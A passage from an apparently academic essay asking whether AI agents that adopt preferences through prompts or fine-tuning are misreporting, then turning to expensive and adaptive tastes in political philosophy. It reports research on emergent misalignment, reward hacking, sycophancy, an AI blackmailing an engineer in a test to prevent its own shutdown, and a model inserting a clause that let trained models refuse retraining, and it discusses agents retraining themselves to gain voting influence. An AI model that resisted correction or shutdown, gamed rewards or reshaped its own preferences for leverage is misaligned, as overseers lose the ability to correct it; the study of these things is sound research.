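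Changing back can also be incomplete. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent running on gpt-4.1-mini a cautious self-description, then replaced it with a decisive one. On five difficult tasks, a second model rated the agent's decisiveness at 2.0 with the old description and 7.0 with the new one. The agent then saved memories of working with users who liked quick, confident answers. When Tallam restored the old description but kept these memories, the rating fell only to 5.4, so

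```
(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68
```

or about two thirds of the change remained. This was a small test, and it didn't include an agent that had kept its cautious description throughout while gathering the same kind of memories. Some of the remaining decisiveness may therefore have come from what the users wanted, and not from the period in which the agent had a different character. Either way, restoring the persona file alone did not bring back the old agent.

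### Elections with assigned preferences

Experiments on strategic voting treat the prompted preference as the real one. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 600 small elections under five voting rules. Each prompt gives the model a "true" ranking of the candidates and shows it everyone else's ballots. A program then checks every ballot the model could have cast to find which would have produced a better winner by the assigned ranking. This is the original standard, with the experimenter's prompt as the source of the original preference. If the model edited the ranking in its own context and then voted honestly by the new one, the program would record a manipulation.

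LLM agents may be unusually reluctant to lie about the preferences they are assigned. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied agents that ranked possible partners in markets such as hiring and school admissions. The agents reported their assigned preferences truthfully much more often than people do in comparable experiments. But their honesty didn't closely follow the incentives. They were not always more truthful under top trading cycles, which is strategyproof, than under a variant of deferred acceptance that isn't.

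Some of this honesty presumably comes from the agents' training or from a failure to notice profitable lies. The difference between lying and adopting a new preference matters most for agents whose honesty comes from training. They might refuse to report 80 while wanting 50, yet accept an edit to their instructions that makes 80 the honest answer.

### Role or agent?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed thinking of a chatbot's behaviour as role-play. An actor who plays a miser doesn't become one. Similarly, if a model has its own preferences behind the persona, a line in the prompt changes only the part it is playing. In that case, the agent that reports 80 is misreporting what it wants.

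Role-play doesn't require such an actor, though, and Shanahan and colleagues wanted to avoid crediting models with human characteristics they lack. Marks and colleagues describe two extremes. In one, the model is a "masked shoggoth", named after a monster from horror fiction, that plays the assistant for its own unknown reasons. In the other, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and wants nothing itself, so any preferences belong to the characters. Marks and colleagues are unsure how close real models come to either.

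The evidence for an underlying preference is mostly that models have a recognizable default. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that models' choices between outcomes fit a consistent utility function, and that the fit improves as models become more capable. They concluded that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough to control such systems. Paul's return to being Claude also suggests an underlying default.

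But a model that only runs characters would also be expected to have a default, since it runs the assistant its developers trained when no persona is in the context. To show that there is an actor behind the persona, one would need evidence that the actor's preferences affect choices while the persona is active.

Gilg and colleagues looked for something like this using a probe that read an internal pattern in Gemma. With no persona, the probe scored benign tasks 4.5 points above harmful ones. Under an evil persona, it scored harmful tasks 1.2 points higher, while a comparison probe that used only the text of the conversation did not reverse. If the assistant's preferences had persisted beneath the evil persona, we would expect the pattern to keep favouring benign tasks. The researchers could also move the rate at which the model chose a task from about 5% to 95%, on average across six personas,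 by strengthening the pattern for one task and weakening it for another. They did not find clear signs of a single set of preferences towards which all the personas leaned.

This favours the view that the prompted character has the preferences, but the evidence is limited. Steering choices in this way didn't work on the larger Qwen model. The evil persona's preferences were also far from the opposite of the assistant's, with a correlation of only −0.15. An instruction to be evil gives little guidance on which of two maths problems to solve, so the model's default preferences may still decide such cases.

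The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-desires rather than to the model itself. This quasi-agent belongs to a particular thread of conversation and memory. On this view, editing a line in the middle of a thread would change an existing agent's quasi-desires, while opening a new thread with a different line would create another agent. An OpenClaw agent is harder to classify because each session starts afresh but the files carry over.

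*Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, a forum post, discusses an exchange in which Chalmers argued that Claude *realizes* the assistant rather than playing it. Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers behind the persona selection model, asked whether a model writing John F. Kennedy's lines would then be realizing Kennedy. The post answers that the assistant character fits the facts better. A model that believed it was Kennedy would soon find evidence against this, such as its ability to write in every common programming language, whereas an AI assistant really does have users and tools. For other traits, no such evidence exists, so a developer can choose them freely. Wanting a budget of 80 seems to be such a trait, since nothing the agent encounters could show that it really wants 50.

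### Which preference came first?

If a model has preferences behind its personas, those are its original preferences, and no prompt changes them. But they may be a poor standard for judging outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) inferred seven models' preferences from their choices between pairs of outcomes, and predicted further choices with 94% accuracy. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if the model's essay, translation or other text was judged the best. Judges preferred the text written for an outcome the model liked over one written for an outcome it disliked only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time. The preferences guided choices between outcomes but did not visibly motivate the models to work for the outcomes they preferred,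 so the original preferences only partly pass the test that the adopted preference has to meet.

Small changes in wording can also shift an agent's original value for an item. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) examines how much models would pay for features of a hotel room or trip. The amounts depended on details such as the currency, the order of the options and the phrasing of the question. If an agent's original value for an item is 10 under one wording and 16 under another, buying it for 15 is a loss of 5 under the first and a gain of 1 under the second.

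If the prompted character is the agent, its original preference is whatever its context gave it before the decision came up. This is easier to identify than a person's original preference, because software can save the persona file and the memory on a given date. After the vote, one could start a copy from the saved version and ask it to judge the result. Tallam's experiment suggests saving both, since an old persona with new memories may judge differently.

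An agent that someone creates for the vote has no earlier version to consult. Suppose Ana wants a budget of 50 and sets up a new agent with the line "You want a budget of 80." The agent has never wanted anything else, so on this reading it neither lies nor changes its mind. With Ben and Cleo reporting 40 and 30, the mean rule sets the budget at 50. Ana is like the owners who hired managers with different aims, and of her preference and the agent's, only hers existed beforehand. Judged by that preference, she gained under the mean rule by writing 80. Under the median rule, she would have had no reason to write anything but 50.

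## Changing preferences through fine-tuning and self-training

Ana could also train her agent to prefer a budget of 80. A language model's output depends on its context and its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues any text. A prompt changes only the context, while further training, or *fine-tuning*, changes the weights. Fine-tuning can therefore affect what the agent does even when the context doesn't mention the new preference.

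The simplest way to train the agent would be to show it thousands of ballots that say 80. But this might teach it only to write 80 on ballots, and it might still choose 50 if it could set a similar budget by itself. By the earlier test, it would then have learned to misreport. Whether it has adopted a new preference depends on how far the effects of training extend beyond the training cases.

### Four ways to change a model

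In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect examples of the behaviour they want and adjust the model's weights to make that behaviour more likely. The content of the examples can matter more than their number. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including one where it could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. They trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted similar temptations. These contained 30 million tokens (words or parts of words), but reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. With transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

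*Preference optimisation* uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. A common version, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the weights to reduce

```
−log σ( β × [ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b)) ] )
```

Here a is the preferred response and b the rejected one. π(a) is the probability the model now gives to a, π₀(a) is the probability it gave before training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The expression equals 0.69 before training. If β is 0.1 and training makes a ten times as likely and b a tenth as likely, it falls to 0.49. The "preference" in the name is a preference between responses. A pair in which a is a ballot of 80 and b is a ballot of 50 could come from someone who wants 80 or from someone who is lying, and the formula is the same in both cases.

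In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used this method to give new characters to three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one. A larger model acted out the character to produce the preferred responses, and the model in training answered normally to produce the rejected ones.

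Either kind of training can use a small set of add-on weights instead of changing the original ones. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each grid of weights W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner grids:

```
W + BA
```

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights. With a rank of 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so the add-on has 10,000 weights. Maiya and colleagues used a rank of 64, which for a grid of this size would require 640,000 weights, about 2.6% of the original number.

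Even a tiny add-on can have large effects. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a single rank-1 add-on for a model with 14 billion weights on 6,000 financial questions with risky answers. The model began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to finance.

Fine-tuning can also take little computing power. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, each training run took about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end AI chip. The best methods significantly reduced faults such as deception and flattery, and they worked on models more than four times as large.

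The fourth approach, *activation steering*, changes no weights at all. It adjusts the model's internal activity while the model is running. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version called persona vectors. Software starts from a description of a trait, such as flattery, and compares the model's average internal activity in responses that show the trait with its average activity in responses that don't. If d is the difference and h is the activity at some point in a later conversation, the software replaces h with

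```
h + αd
```

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Adjusting α allows finer control than a prompt, but doubling it may not move an ideal budget twice as far.

Steering can also make a model incoherent. When Maiya and colleagues steered a model towards sarcasm and asked it about vaccines, it produced a rant in capital letters with long chains of hyphenated words. A judge model rated the trained characters more coherent than the steered ones in 78–94% of comparisons, depending on the underlying model.

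### Undoing the change

Setting α back to zero ends the steering, and deleting a LoRA add-on restores the original model exactly. If training has overwritten the original weights, restoring them requires a saved copy. Without one, the only option is to train the model in the opposite direction, and it is hard to tell how well this works.

Rao and colleagues first thought the misbehaviour was remarkably easy to reverse. They had made their model misbehave by training it on risky answers to financial questions, and then trained it on safe answers to the same questions. The misbehaviour fell sharply after only 40 examples, and the model stayed well behaved even when they trained it on the risky answers again. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the risky answers could make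 the recovered model misbehave again. Based on the first result, Finn might have adopted an ideal of 100 for one vote, wrongly believing that 40 examples would restore his original ideal.

Trained preferences also don't fade during a conversation as prompted ones tend to, because the weights stay the same until someone changes them. The effects may even survive further training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. But Rao and colleagues cite evidence that further training tends to pull models back towards what they learned originally, so the effects may not always last.

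In the earlier budget example, the share ρ of Finn's change that survives each year would stay at 1 unless someone retrained him. With an add-on, his operator could set ρ to zero after the first vote.

### Do the model's choices change?

Maiya and colleagues tested their characters through choices instead of questionnaires. They gave a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. A second model read the response and judged which trait the first had chosen. They repeated this 25,000 times with about 150 traits and ranked the traits by how often the model picked them.

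The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after each model had learned the loving character. The models also began to avoid opposing traits that did not appear in the written statements. For example, models with the loving character became less inclined to be arrogant.

Trained models also usually stayed in character when the researchers told them to stop role-playing and respond as their real selves, while prompted models often went back to being ordinary assistants. On average, trained models stayed in character more reliably than steered ones too. This is some evidence that training changes a model's default character rather than just adding a role.

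However, most of these traits concern how a model talks. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the caring, casual and poetic versions of one model all refused to help, each in its own style. A preference for a budget of 80 concerns outcomes, and these tests don't show that training would instil it equally well.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Rao and colleagues' model belongs to a line of research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. They cite a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated questions, while closely matched training without the insecure code did not. They also cite a study in which training on aesthetic preferences was enough to cause the effect.

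Even accurate training examples can have unwanted effects. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user gave the correct solution to an arithmetic problem and the model confirmed it. This could teach a model to confirm wrong solutions too, such as a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6).

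The persona selection model described earlier could explain this. Risky financial advice suggests a careless or malicious adviser, who would also give bad advice about other things. Many ballots for 80 could likewise suggest someone who favours higher public spending in general, and an agent trained on them might come to want larger budgets for everything.

The spread isn't uniform, however. Rao and colleagues measured it by asking eight harmless questions 50 times each, but they saw no strong effect on a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found broad but uneven effects. A model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training partly predicted how badly it would behave on that question afterwards.

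### Character training that stays narrow

Developers who want good behaviour to spread often find that it doesn't. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also saw this in Anthropic's models. Training on tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in their test cut the rate of misbehaviour on the test to about 1%, but didn't reduce misbehaviour in broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

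But they also found training whose effects spread to other situations. It used conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as 85 million tokens of the earlier dilemmas, and the resulting model did best overall in a broader audit. This depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each response before training to fit its constitution more closely, and without this step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In a separate experiment, a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although many of the stories only described ordinary conversations.

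The disagreement is smaller than it first seems, because Lindsey's remark is about what *often* happens, and the advice data show that it doesn't have to. Examples of the right action seem to teach a model what to do in similar cases, while examples that also explain the action seem to teach something more general. This doesn't fully explain emergent misalignment, since insecure code and risky financial advice come with no explanation of bad values. Their effects may spread because the bad behaviour itself reveals so much about the character, whereas almost any character would refuse to blackmail someone. Nobody has settled the question, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

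Training can also attach a preference to one character rather than to the whole model. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. An agent could therefore vote for 80 under one name and want 50 again under another.

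### What spreading means for one vote

Suppose Finn is a software agent that would gain 13.3 in the budget vote by coming to want 100. It also makes 50 other decisions for its owner in the same year. The training changes a share s of these, and each changed decision costs 1 by Finn's original preferences. Ignoring the cost of the training itself, the change is worth

```
13.3 − 50s
```

which is positive if the training affects fewer than about 27% of the other decisions. If it affects half of them, Finn ends up 11.7 worse off.

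Finn would therefore like the training to be as narrow as possible. If s is zero, Finn keeps the whole gain, but its new ideal guides only its ballot. The new ideal then looks like a lie, even though Finn may no longer be able to vote any other way. An adopted preference broad enough to count clearly as genuine will usually affect decisions that Finn did not want to change.

Finn also has to choose before it knows s. The method Zhang and colleagues tested would give it only a rough forecast, so it could easily plan like Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent. Finn could first train a copy of itself and observe the copy's other decisions, but it would catch only the side effects it thought to look for. Reading the copy's written reasoning may not be enough either, because Lindsey reports that Anthropic's newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

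### Models that write their own training data

In all these experiments, people decided what the model should become, whereas an agent that adopts a preference for strategic reasons would have to decide this itself. Some systems already carry out part of the process.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduces SEAL, in which a model writes "self-edits" containing new training data and, optionally, training settings. SEAL fine-tunes the model on each self-edit and tests the result. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of self-edits that raised its score. In one experiment, the model turned passages into training data and then answered questions about them without seeing the passages. Its accuracy was 47.0%, up from 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. Its own data also worked better than data written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

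A self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that both SEAL and its own follow-up study on another model limit self-edits to training data and settings. A fixed procedure then uses these to update the weights. The model doesn't choose the task or how it is scored. The gain from 33.5% to 47.0% is in skill, and doesn't show whether the model's preferences changed.

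Self-training can also change what a model tends to do. Africa and Mani studied seven methods that train a model to be consistent with itself. In one, the model drafts an answer, improves it, and trains on the improved version. They applied these methods to 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Two methods reduced *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs. But depending on the method, only 12–42% of runs made models less sycophantic, and most of the rest made them more so.

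Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose a model writes three answers, picks the one it scores highest and trains on that. If 30% of its answers are flattering and it always scores these above the others, the chosen answer is flattering whenever at least one of the three is, which happens

```
1 − 0.7³ = 66%
```

of the time. If it always scores them lower, the figure is 0.3³, or about 3%. Africa and Mani prove the general version, in which a tendency grows if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and shrinks if they are less likely to. In their experiments, though, selection wasn't the main cause of the improvements. Training on the model's own answers without any selection explained much of the fall in reward hacking and emergent misalignment.

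Neither the models nor the researchers chose these particular changes in advance. In this they resemble the shifts in the choice-blindness experiments.

Maiya and colleagues come closer to deliberate self-change. After the first stage of training, each model wrote 10,000 descriptions of its own character and had 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers then trained it on this material. People had chosen the characters, but the models filled in the details. A model with the relaxed character, for example, wrote that "Llama" stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight principles it lived by. The researchers then had the original model answer a question and the trained model continue the conversation, and scored how well a classifier could recognize the intended character, with 1 as a perfect score. Training on the self-written material raised the scores from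 between 0.66 and 0.84 to between 0.86 and 0.95.

A model could also influence training without being asked to. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026) describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents that would train a model to accept correction, even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause that allowed a model to decline to carry out a change it found abhorrent. The trained model still never consented to retraining it objected to. When Lundqvist asked about the clause, Claude replied that it had probably copied a common form of such rules. This is a single anecdote, and Lundqvist doesn't claim that Claude was scheming. If Claude had a motive, it would have been to protect a model's existing preferences, as Omohundro's argument predicts, rather than to exchange them for more useful ones.

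None of these studies shows a model choosing to change its own preferences to gain influence over a collective decision, though the separate abilities exist. Models can write training data that changes them, and such data can change what they choose. In Chen and colleagues' study, AI agents designed and carried out the half-hour training runs, and did better than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But those agents were changing another model, on people's instructions.

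An experiment could look for the missing step by giving a model an ideal budget of 60, two fellow voters who report 40, and a tool for fine-tuning itself before the vote. In some runs the model could also lie on its ballot, and in others software would read its ideal directly. If the model retrains itself to gain influence, it should do so under the mean rule, mostly when it can't lie, and then choose a higher budget in a later decision that it makes alone. Retraining would gain it nothing under the median rule, so if it retrained itself just as often there, it would have some other reason.

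## Whether a deliberately cultivated preference should count

A town has money for either a concert hall or a swimming pool. The hall is worth 4 to Tilda, and the pool is worth 3 each to Uwe and Vera. None of them has any use for the other building. The town adds up these values and builds whatever has the higher total, so it is about to choose the pool by 6 to 4. Tilda then spends a year learning to love opera, purely to change the result. The hall is now worth 10 to her, and she will love opera for the rest of her life.

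If the town counts Tilda's new value, the hall wins 10 to 6. (Rescaling everyone's utilities before adding them would block this particular change, but it wouldn't settle whether she deserves the extra weight.) Choosing the hall over the pool lowers total welfare from 6 to 4 by the residents' original values, but raises it from 6 to 10 by their present ones. Tilda isn't lying, and if the town builds the pool, she will miss something she loves. Whether this gives her a claim on Uwe and Vera is a moral question.

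### Expensive tastes

Philosophers have discussed this question mainly in connection with money. According to one view, called equality of welfare, a just society gives people whatever resources they need to be equally well off, measured by their enjoyment or by how far they get what they want. Ronald Dworkin objected with the case of Louis, who deliberately cultivates refined tastes. In Cohen's (1989) retelling in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Louis now needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Equality of welfare seems to require everyone else to pay for them.

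Suppose ten people share 1,000 units of resources, and each unit gives its owner 1 unit of welfare. Everyone gets 100 units. Louis then changes his tastes so that each unit gives him half as much welfare. Keeping everyone's welfare equal now requires giving Louis twice as many units as each of the others, about 182 for him and 91 for each of them.

Judged by his new tastes, Louis is worse off, because his welfare has fallen from 100 to 91 like everyone else's. Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, notes that choosing such a taste looks irrational at first, and that people's reasons for choosing it could affect how others should treat it. But judged by his original tastes, Louis has gained 82 units. Like the egalitarian bargaining rule, equality of welfare therefore gives an agent that plans by its original preferences a reason to become harder to please.

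Dworkin (1981) also makes a more general argument in *What is equality*. He imagines Jack and Jill, who have the same resources and health and enjoy their days about equally. Jack thinks any busy life is valuable, but Jill has read Nietzsche and considers her own life mostly a failure. Moving money from Jack to Jill until they rate their lives equally would be absurd, because they differ only in their beliefs about what makes a life good.

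To avoid this, one could count only reasonable regrets. Jill can't reasonably regret lacking superhuman powers, or lacking a life that would have required an unfair share of the world's resources. But deciding which regrets are reasonable requires knowing what a fair share is, so fairness can't be defined as equality of welfare. Measuring enjoyment instead doesn't solve the problem, since people disagree about how much enjoyment matters. Making them equal in enjoyment would leave them unequal in things that many of them value more.

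Dworkin preferred equality of resources, in which people get equal shares and pay for their own tastes. Suppose each building costs 60 and the town gives each resident 30 to spend on public projects or on themselves. Uwe and Vera can pay for the pool together. Tilda can spend her 30 on trips to hear opera, but she can't pay for the hall however much she loves it, so her year of effort hasn't increased her influence.

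### Does it matter that she chose it?

Tilda would get the same 30 if she had loved opera since childhood. Cohen objects to this part of Dworkin's view. In one example, Fred loves fishing, which he can easily afford. Paul can't help hating fishing, and he loves photography, which he can't afford. Cohen would subsidize Paul's photography because his expensive taste is bad luck, but he wouldn't pay for Louis's claret because Louis chose to develop a taste for it.

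Cohen doesn't blame Louis for developing an expensive taste, since people may have all sorts of reasons for doing so, but he doesn't think others should have to pay for it. If the same principle applies to votes, Tilda can ask the town to count only 4, though she could have asked it to count the full 10 if she had always loved opera.

This test may be too harsh for agents that can edit themselves. Cohen asks both whether people could have avoided a disadvantage and whether they could overcome it now. A Paul who could delete his love of photography with no effort or loss would have no claim to a subsidy, even though he never chose to love photography. The same would apply to every expensive preference such an agent had.

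Cohen later revised his view in *Expensive Taste Rides Again* (2004), which Knight (2009) examines in detail in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*. One revision is that people can be denied compensation only if they are responsible for the *expense* of a taste, not just for having it. In Knight's example, Steve learned to love steak when a steak cost £2, and the price has since risen unexpectedly to £10. If each steak gives him 10 units of welfare, £10 would once have bought him 50 units and now buys 10. He chose the taste but not the expense, so he can ask for compensation. Tilda has no such excuse, because her plan worked by making Uwe and Vera bear a cost.

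The other revision concerns tastes that rest on a judgement that something is valuable. Cohen came to think that even if people choose such a taste, it may be unreasonable to expect them to avoid it or give it up, because doing so would alienate them from something deep in themselves. Paul can therefore keep his claim if he thinks photography is worthwhile, even if he could change his taste for it.

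Tilda now thinks that opera is worthwhile too. But Knight argues that on Cohen's view, valuing a thing excuses people only if they valued it before they developed the taste. Someone who cultivates a taste first and comes to identify with it afterwards has no such excuse. This describes Tilda, at least if she had no particular regard for opera when she began.

However, Knight doubts that Cohen can keep this distinction. Cohen's example of a taste without a value judgement is his own liking for Diet Coke. But anyone who deliberately cultivates a taste must see some value in doing so, and even someone who tries the drink out of curiosity thinks its taste is worth discovering. If judgements like these count as excuses, almost every chosen taste qualifies, and Cohen's view comes close to equality of welfare. If only judgements about the drink itself count, Knight sees no moral basis for the difference,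 since the curious person would also have had to act against their values to avoid the taste.

Tilda judged that getting the hall was worth a year's effort. If any value judgement can excuse a taste, this one could excuse hers, even though it was her motive for influencing the vote. This seems a good reason to reject the broader reading, but the narrower one still lacks a justification. Knight suggests asking instead whether value judgements make people less than fully responsible for their tastes, and leaves the answer open.

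### Learning to want less

People can also come to want less because they expect to get less. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster calls such preferences *adaptive*. His standard example is La Fontaine's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who counts only what the fox wants would see no loss in denying him the grapes. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

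Expensive and adaptive tastes can both distort a policy of equal satisfaction. Prospect's review of *Sovereign Virtue*, a later book by Dworkin, mentions Amartya Sen's point that men generally learn to expect more from life than women do. Satisfying men to the same degree therefore takes more resources, so a society that aimed for equal satisfaction would give men more.

Elster contrasts adaptation with deliberate *character planning*, in which people recognize what they can't have and decide to shape their preferences accordingly. Someone who is always hungry might cultivate a liking for cheap food so as to be able to afford more of it. Elster considers this compatible with autonomy, or even good for it, while adaptation undermines it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three different accounts of the distinction in Elster's book and argues that each fails:

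- Adaptation is a causal process. But so, presumably, is character planning.
- Adaptation is unconscious. But so is the way we come to want food or sleep, and nobody thinks that this threatens our autonomy.
- In character planning, people shape their desires to fit their higher-order preferences, meaning preferences about what to want. But a woman raised to obey her husband may want to have only obedient desires, and this higher-order preference could itself be an adaptation to having few options.

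Colburn proposes that the problem is *covert influence*. An influence is covert if it can explain a person's preference only while it stays hidden from that person. For example, if a cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, the audience may come to want some. If they find out, they may reject the desire or find reasons of their own to want ice cream. Either way, the advertisement is no longer the full explanation. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realizes that he believes it merely because they are out of reach.

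Tilda knows why she started listening to opera. If she can remember this and still love the music for its own sake, her influence on herself isn't covert. But if her love would disappear whenever she thought about the vote, she would have to hide its origin from herself, and Colburn's test would count against it. Kavka's toxin puzzle involves a similar difficulty.

Choice therefore counts against Tilda on Cohen's view but in her favour on Colburn's. These views are compatible because a preference can be entirely one's own without giving anyone else a duty to help satisfy it.

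Discounting every preference with a suspicious history, to avoid drawing these distinctions, would be especially bad for people who have adapted to deprivation. Suppose Wanda has always carried water from the river and values a village well at only 3. She would value it at 8 if she had grown up with running water. Her richer neighbour Xaver values an ornamental fountain at 5. The well already loses to the fountain by 3 to 5 because Wanda has learned to expect so little. If the planner gave her adapted preference no weight, the well would lose by 0 to 5.

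Tilda's history made her claim larger and Wanda's made hers smaller, so the same discount can't correct both. Wanda's claim would have to be raised to 8, but then the planner would be acting on a preference Wanda doesn't have, and could use similar reasoning to override anything else she asked for. Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators are willing to dismiss adaptive preferences altogether, though many criticize them. One can take Wanda's preference into account and still object to the conditions that led her to want so little.

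### Leaving some preferences out of the sum

Utilitarians who care about satisfying preferences usually ask only whether people get what they want. Under the definition in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, people don't even have to know that they got it, and how they came to want it makes no difference.

In a 1977 essay, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi proposed that the social sum should use the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. It should also leave out antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarians count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't require us to help that person hurt someone else.

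Other philosophers make similar exclusions. Cohen accepts John Rawls's objection to counting the pleasure people take in discriminating against others, and thinks anyone who wants to equalize welfare should equalize only "inoffensive welfare". Dworkin argues that even the best version of equality of welfare would ignore whether people's political preferences are satisfied.

One objection to excluding some preferences is that it can leave everyone worse off by their own preferences. Suppose Yann and Zoe can both have large gardens, worth 5 to each of them, or both have small ones, worth 3. With large gardens, each envies the other's, which reduces the value to each from 5 to 2. Both would therefore prefer small gardens, but a planner who ignores envy will give them large ones, because the total value is then 10 rather than 6.

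Another difficulty is deciding which preferences are antisocial. A tenant's resentment of a landlord who cheated them may be justified. If the planner excludes it along with all other resentment, people who have been treated badly may again lose some of their influence on the outcome.

Tilda's preference passes both of Harsanyi's tests. Loving opera isn't malicious, and more information or more careful thinking wouldn't stop her from loving it. The objection to her preference is that she acquired it to win the vote, and neither test covers why a person acquired a preference.

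The town could instead exclude any preference that someone adopted in order to influence the decision. It would then count Tilda's value as 4. But suppose a neighbour happened to come to love opera in the same year, and the hall is now worth 10 to each of them. The town would count the neighbour's full 10, although both would miss the hall equally. One could defend this policy as a way to discourage manipulation, but it no longer measures how much people would gain from the hall.

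### Who decides which changes are legitimate?

The town might want to let its residents' values settle whether Tilda's new preference should count. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that this can't work in general. Baum considers proposals to give AI systems the combined values of society. Designers of such a system must first decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't derive these decisions from society's combined values, because there are no combined values until the decisions are made.

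Baum extends this argument to manipulation, which he defines broadly as changing society's combined values in a way that leads to a result one prefers. This includes killing people who disagree, spreading disinformation and voting tactically, but also teaching ethics, which most people consider good. A society therefore needs a standard for telling good manipulation from bad. Since that standard affects the combined values, it can't come from them either.

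Tilda's case shows the circle. Suppose the town first votes on whether to count original or present values in the main decision. Counting present values leads to the hall, and counting original ones leads to the pool, so Tilda supports present values, while Uwe and Vera support original ones. If the town uses present values in this preliminary vote, present values win by 10 to 6. If it uses original values, original values win by 6 to 4.

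An existing law could break the circle, but only by moving the problem back to when the law was made, because the town had to decide whose values to count then too. Baum allows that a manipulation may be bad because an earlier collective decision prohibited it. If the town had decided before Tilda's year of opera to count only values held before it, she would have had no reason to change hers.

Baum's other option is to use a moral theory that doesn't depend on combining people's values. An AI system could, for example, aim for the greatest total happiness, or generally do so but follow society's values where that reduces happiness only slightly. This may prevent the worst abuses. Killing one's opponents is wrong under many moral theories, even if a rule that counts only the living would not penalize it. But Tilda's love of opera is real, so the hall may well produce more happiness than the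 pool. Baum acknowledges that people could manipulate such a system too, by changing their capacity for happiness.

Tilda's change is harder to ignore because it is permanent. If she had stopped loving opera the day after the vote, counting her value as 10 would not have benefited anyone for long. Because her love of opera will last, a town that uses her original value will deny her something worth 10 to her for life and give Uwe and Vera something worth 6 in total. But making an exception for her would encourage others to cultivate preferences too. If Uwe and Vera each learned to value the pool at 6, it would win by 12 to 10, and Tilda would spend her life without something she had taught herself to love.

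A ban on counting Tilda's new preference also becomes harder to justify as time passes. Suppose the town considers starting an opera festival twenty years later. By then Tilda will have loved opera for a long time, and she didn't learn to love it to win that vote. The town could reasonably count her original value when it chooses between the hall and the pool, and her new one when it decides on the festival.

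## Definitions of truthfulness that survive self-modification

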